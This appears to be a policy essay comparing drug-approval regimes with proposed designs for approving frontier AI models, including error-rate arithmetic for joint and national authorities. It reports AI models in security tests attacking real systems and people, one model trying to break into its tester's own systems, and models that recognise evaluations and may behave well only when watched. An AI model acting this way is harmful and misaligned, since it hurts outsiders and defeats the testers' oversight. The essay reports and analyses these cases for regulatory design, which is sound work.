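Before a drug is approved, the people who take it are trial volunteers, but an AI model can harm outsiders while its developer or a government is still testing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, missed one of the four, a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own test. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment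 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented any of these incidents.

A country that refuses to approve a drug can keep it out fairly well. The United States kept thalidomide off its market, and Salvador reports that the drug caused 17 abnormal births there, compared with thousands of affected children worldwide. Refusing to approve a hosted AI model protects a country less, because a hacker in a country that allows the model can still use it to attack a hospital in one that doesn't. If the model's weights are published, refusing approval gives a country almost no protection.

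A hosted AI model can be withdrawn faster than a drug, but a model whose weights have been published cannot be withdrawn at all. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 worldwide on the day it received the American order, whereas the EU-wide drug removals that Lane and colleagues studied took at least 93 days from the start of the review. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died. Inspectors could not collect a model's published weights in this way, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

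Salvador argues that a regulator that can order recalls also controls release, and so is an approval regulator in all but name. By that standard the European Commission already approves frontier models, since it can order a company to withdraw one. But drug history suggests that the two powers differ in practice. France could have withdrawn benfluorex at any time after the first case reports arrived in 1999, but took ten years to do so. A product stays on the market while a regulator delays a recall, whereas a delay in approval keeps it off.

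### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike a drug's chemistry, an AI model's behavior may depend on whether it is being studied. AISI researchers track this in pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of runs of one pre-release test considered whether it was being evaluated.

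That does not invalidate 96% of the results, because a model can notice a test and still act as it would have otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits looked at something narrower. Investigators used tools for reading a model's internal states to find cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. They found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior, or by how much.

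A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model that recognizes evaluations could appear harmless in them and act differently after release. When Mythos 5 attacked real people during the British test, it often reasoned that they were part of a simulation. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its justifications for this were invalid. In replications of the test, it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of a problem, whatever the model writes about simulations. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated is dangerous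 in itself.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 10% of real tasks, but it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and always behaves well when it does. Testers would see the dangerous behavior in 0.4% of runs, so they would need about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 29 if the model never suspected a test. The British figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but AISI said it could not rule out a similar effect in its tests of two earlier models.

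After announced visits failed to uncover the PIP breast implant fraud, the EU required unannounced inspections of medical device makers. The AI equivalent is a test that looks like ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built one that the models they tried could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. That was in April 2026, and later models may be better at telling the difference. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings, so that they can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not write that down. Both methods need developers' cooperation, which a voluntary system cannot guarantee.

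A passed test of a model's behavior therefore deserves less weight in approval than a successful drug trial, and monitoring after release deserves more. Tests of ability, such as whether a model can complete a simulated cyberattack, are less affected, since a success is evidence of ability even if the model suspected it was being tested. But a failure might be deliberate, and cheating can inflate a score. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

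### Proposals for approving AI models

Salvador's proposal, the most detailed, is based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. Any developer planning to train a model above a large computing threshold would first need a training authorization, which would set out the schedule, the model's expected abilities and the developer's security measures. During training, the regulator and the developer would list the requirements and plan how to test each one. The developer would then run the tests, and the regulator would check the results and issue a document stating how the developer may use the model.

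Starting approval before training covers harm during testing and protects the weights, which a foreign state could steal before any release. Salvador cites American commercial aviation's two deaths since 2010 as evidence that certification works. But aviation is an easier case, because engineers have learned from a century of crashes and know most of the ways an aircraft can fail. Salvador concedes that demonstrating safety may be the most troubling obstacle, since nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements for AI. If the regulator and the developer wrote the list together, they would also recreate the problem that the European Ombudsman found in the EMA's advice to companies. The same remedy, having some officials advise on the tests and others judge the results, should work here.

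Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines and reputation, is more skeptical of copying the agency. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly if governments apply it in a simple way. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, harms can spread beyond the user, and several companies may build and run one system together. The lack of reliable probabilities seems the most serious problem. A drug trial can estimate the rate of liver damage with a margin of error, but no current test can do the same for the probability that a model will contribute to a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of these difficulties.

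Work from 2025 mostly concerns how to set up an approval system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that American approval modeled on that for aircraft, drugs or nuclear power would be constitutional, and more flexible than existing schemes because agencies could write the detailed rules. A clear law would improve on the disputed export powers that the Commerce Department used in June. The promise of flexibility is less convincing, because the EU passed its stricter medical device law in 2017 and some devices still have until 2028 to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing requirements in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need permission, as for rocket launches and some biological experiments. It also proposes international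 institutions modeled on the nuclear inspectorate and the non-proliferation treaty.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes to compare one central authority with many separate ones. They found that a central body would have advantages in efficiency and political power, but could be slow and brittle and might struggle to attract members if its rules were strict. The EU eased this last problem by starting small. In 1995, central approval was compulsory only for biotechnology drugs, and it will not be compulsory for nearly all new substances until 2028.

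*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organization certify countries instead of companies or models. A country would qualify by regulating its developers to an agreed standard. Members could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of specialized chips to those countries. Checking regulators before other countries have to rely on them addresses the distrust that ruined Europe's recognition schemes before 1995. But Germany had officially authorized TÜV Rheinland, the firm that certified PIP, so authorizing a certifier does not guarantee that it does good work. Trade penalties would also have little force against the country that designs most of the chips.

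### The five authorities again

The earlier example had five authorities that each wrongly approved 10% of unsafe products. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and needs permission from only one of the five. An unsafe model then has a 41% chance of release, as before, but the consequences are worse because one wrong approval permanently exposes everyone, rather than a fifth of the population as with drugs.

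If each of the five countries has one company with a similarly dangerous model, and each company applies only at home, there is the same 41% chance that at least one of the models is released, even though no developer has shopped around. To bring the risk back down to 10%, every authority would have to cut the share of unsafe models it approves from 10% to 2.1%. If four did so and the fifth approved 30% of unsafe models, the risk would be 36%.

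If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, each country can block it. The table compares the two cases. It assumes that recognition gives the developer one attempt with a lead country it did not choose, and that shared tests give the five verdicts a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Unsafe weights released to the world | Safe weights never released | People with access to an unsafe hosted model | People without access to a safe hosted model |
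|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national decisions | 41% | 0.001% | 10% | 10% |
| Recognition of a lead country | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Joint approval, three votes of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Joint approval, four votes of five | 0.05% | 8.1% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Shared tests, separate decisions | 25% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The last two columns are averages over many models and count harm only in the countries that allow the model, which is reasonable for bad medical advice but not for hacking. If half the possible harm crosses borders as soon as one country opens its market, separate decisions let through about 25% of the harm that a worldwide release would cause, instead of 10%. Blocking a model at the border therefore works best against harms that, like those of drugs, stay within the countries that allow it.

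Joint approval has the lowest rates of wrongful release in the table, but that result depends on the votes being independent. If the committee's verdicts also correlated at 0.5, a majority would wrongly release 5.4% of unsafe models. Test awareness could raise the rate further. If a fifth of unsafe models behaved well in every government's tests, a single authority would approve 28% of unsafe models, a three-of-five majority 21%, and a unanimous committee 20%. Adding authorities could not reduce the figure below a fifth, because all of them would see the same good behavior.

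The right voting rule also depends on how a model is released. In this example, requiring four votes of five becomes better than a simple majority once the expected harm from unsafe models exceeds nine times the expected benefit from safe ones. A simple majority may be enough for hosted models, because the effects of a mistaken approval can be short-lived. Publishing a model's weights makes a mistake lasting, which could easily push the ratio past nine. Regulators could then reasonably accept that 8% of safe models would never be published, especially if their developers could still offer them as hosted services.

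### Four designs compared

The table gives a judgment on each design, based on the drug and device evidence.

| | Separate national decisions | Recognition of a lead country | One joint approval | Shared tests, separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Late in small markets | Quick after the first approval | Same date everywhere, but slower than the fastest agency | Close to the fastest agency |
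| Wrongful release | Confined to some markets, except for weights | Worst if developers choose the lead | Lowest in theory, unproven in practice | Confined to some markets, but errors more often shared |
| Wrongful refusal | Confined to some markets | Can spread to every market | Reaches everyone | Confined to some markets |
| Capture | Varies by country | Most exposed | No choice of assessor, but one target for lobbying | Testers exposed, decisions less so |
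| Removal | Uneven | Uneven without a joint review | Everywhere at once | Uneven without a joint review |

Small countries with separate systems, such as Switzerland, wait longer for new drugs mainly because companies apply there late. An AI developer has less reason to delay because it can launch a service in every country on the same day, but 20 governments with 20 different tests would give it a reason. Joint approval of AI would have to be much faster than the EMA's. A review of Fable 5 that began on its release date and took the EMA's average of 421 days would end in August 2027, and Anthropic had released two successors by mid-November 2026. Shared review has the best record on speed. Switzerland approved the new drugs it assessed with its Access Consortium partners only 17 days after the EU did.

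Medical devices are the best warning about wrongful release, because any one of more than 70 certifiers can open the whole EU market to a device. Devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of safety alerts and recalls, although looser evidence requirements could explain the gap. Recognizing a lead country's AI approval would have the same weakness if other countries stopped doing their own checks. Joint approval looks safer in the arithmetic, but that advantage is harder to find in practice. Of the eight newer drugs that left the whole EU market, four had come through the centralized procedure and four through other routes, too few to show whether the committee prevents mistakes.

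The main drawback of a single decision is the risk of wrongful refusal. The United States fully approved lecanemab 21 months before the EU authorized it for a narrower group. A single regulator would have had to impose one of these judgments on everyone. Recognition carries a similar risk, because arbitration of a European drug dispute can end in refusal for every country involved. When governments disagree about values, such as how much hacking risk to accept in return for better programming tools, separate decisions let each act on its own view.

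Recognition is the most open to capture if the developer can choose its examiner. In Europe, companies chose five agencies to lead most assessments, although no study has shown that this harmed patients. For AI, the developer's home country seems likely to lead instead, and its regulator may want the domestic industry to succeed. The American testing center, for example, has a duty to oppose foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

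Private testers can also be influenced by the developers they evaluate. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) critiques Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review too. It made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. METR disclosed more than the device certifiers did, but a public tester should not need the developer's permission to publish a bad result.

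A single decision has the clearest advantage when a product needs to be removed, because it prevents the product from staying on sale in some countries after others have removed it, as the painkiller nimesulide did. The other designs could gain much of this benefit by copying the 2012 rule under which one country's suspension triggers a joint review. No design can remove an AI model once its weights have been published.

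Shared tests with separate national decisions therefore suit hosted models best, provided that a suspension in one country triggers a joint review. This approach avoids the long queues of separate systems and leaves value judgments to national governments. Its main weakness is that one lenient country could let a model out. That risk matters most for models with published weights, so for those a joint vote is worth the delays and refusals it causes.

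### Secrecy and national security

The American framework depends on a classified hacking test, which the National Security Agency is unlikely to show to a committee of 20 governments. Drug agencies across the EU do read confidential company files, and Salvador notes that the aircraft designs the FAA protects are rarely stolen. But a leaked hacking test could do more harm than a leaked trial report, because it could help someone attack a power grid.

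Governments could share scores and keep the test questions secret, as the British and American institutes did when they published results for Kimi K3. Countries that receive only scores have to trust the tester, as they do when they recognize another country's approval. A second agency with security clearance could repeat a sample of the tests, which would reduce that problem, at least among close allies.

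### Countries that stay out

A joint body without the United States or China would have no say over the leading developers' decisions at home, but it could still control access to its members' markets. Drug companies apply to the EMA a median of 49 days after applying to their first agency, because one application gives them access to 27 countries. A large bloc could attract AI developers in the same way.

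This leverage does not extend to published weights. If a country outside the system approves 30% of its own unsafe models for publication, even the strictest committee elsewhere cannot lower that figure, and member countries can only prepare for attacks that use those models. Cihon and colleagues' warning applies here, since strict rules would make the two countries less likely to join. A narrow first agreement covering only the publication of models with strong hacking or biological abilities would require less of them. Both governments have reason to fear others having such models, but neither has offered to let foreigners vote on its companies' releases.

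### Few testers and few developers

Very few public bodies can test a frontier model, and one accident can halt their testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 during the pause. If one institute had tested for the whole world, the release would have been delayed or gone ahead without the tests.

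The scarcity of expert staff is still a reason for countries to pool them. AI institutes could lend staff to joint assessments, each led by two institutes, as national drug agencies do for the EMA. AISI agreed in May to share research findings and good testing practice with its Australian counterpart. Its joint tests with the American center show that staff from two countries can work on the same model. Smaller countries would gain the most, since few could build a test like the simulated 32-step network attack on their own.

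Frontier AI has few developers, which makes reviews manageable but gives each company more power over the reviewer. An agency needs the developer's help to test a model with its safeguards switched off, and if it offends one company, it may lose access to a large share of the models it has to review. A legal right of access would remove that threat. The small number of models also makes it hard to learn which approval design works. The drug comparison would need 750 products per route, and at 20 frontier models a year, that would take more than 37 years for each design. Regulators would have to learn from near misses and repeated tests instead of counting disasters.

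### An error that reaches everyone

The strongest argument against a single authority is that nobody is left outside it to notice its mistakes. The EMA refused the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after the FDA had approved it, and Germany spotted the rare clots from the AstraZeneca vaccine while the EMA was still reporting that the total number of clots was normal. A joint AI body would lose that check if its members gave up their own testing.

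Countries that approve frontier AI jointly could each keep the right to suspend a hosted model in their own territory until a joint review ends, as EU countries can with a centrally approved drug. An institute that took no part in the original assessment could also retest every approved model with its own methods. For models with published weights, this second test would have to come before the approval vote, because the weights can't be recalled after release.
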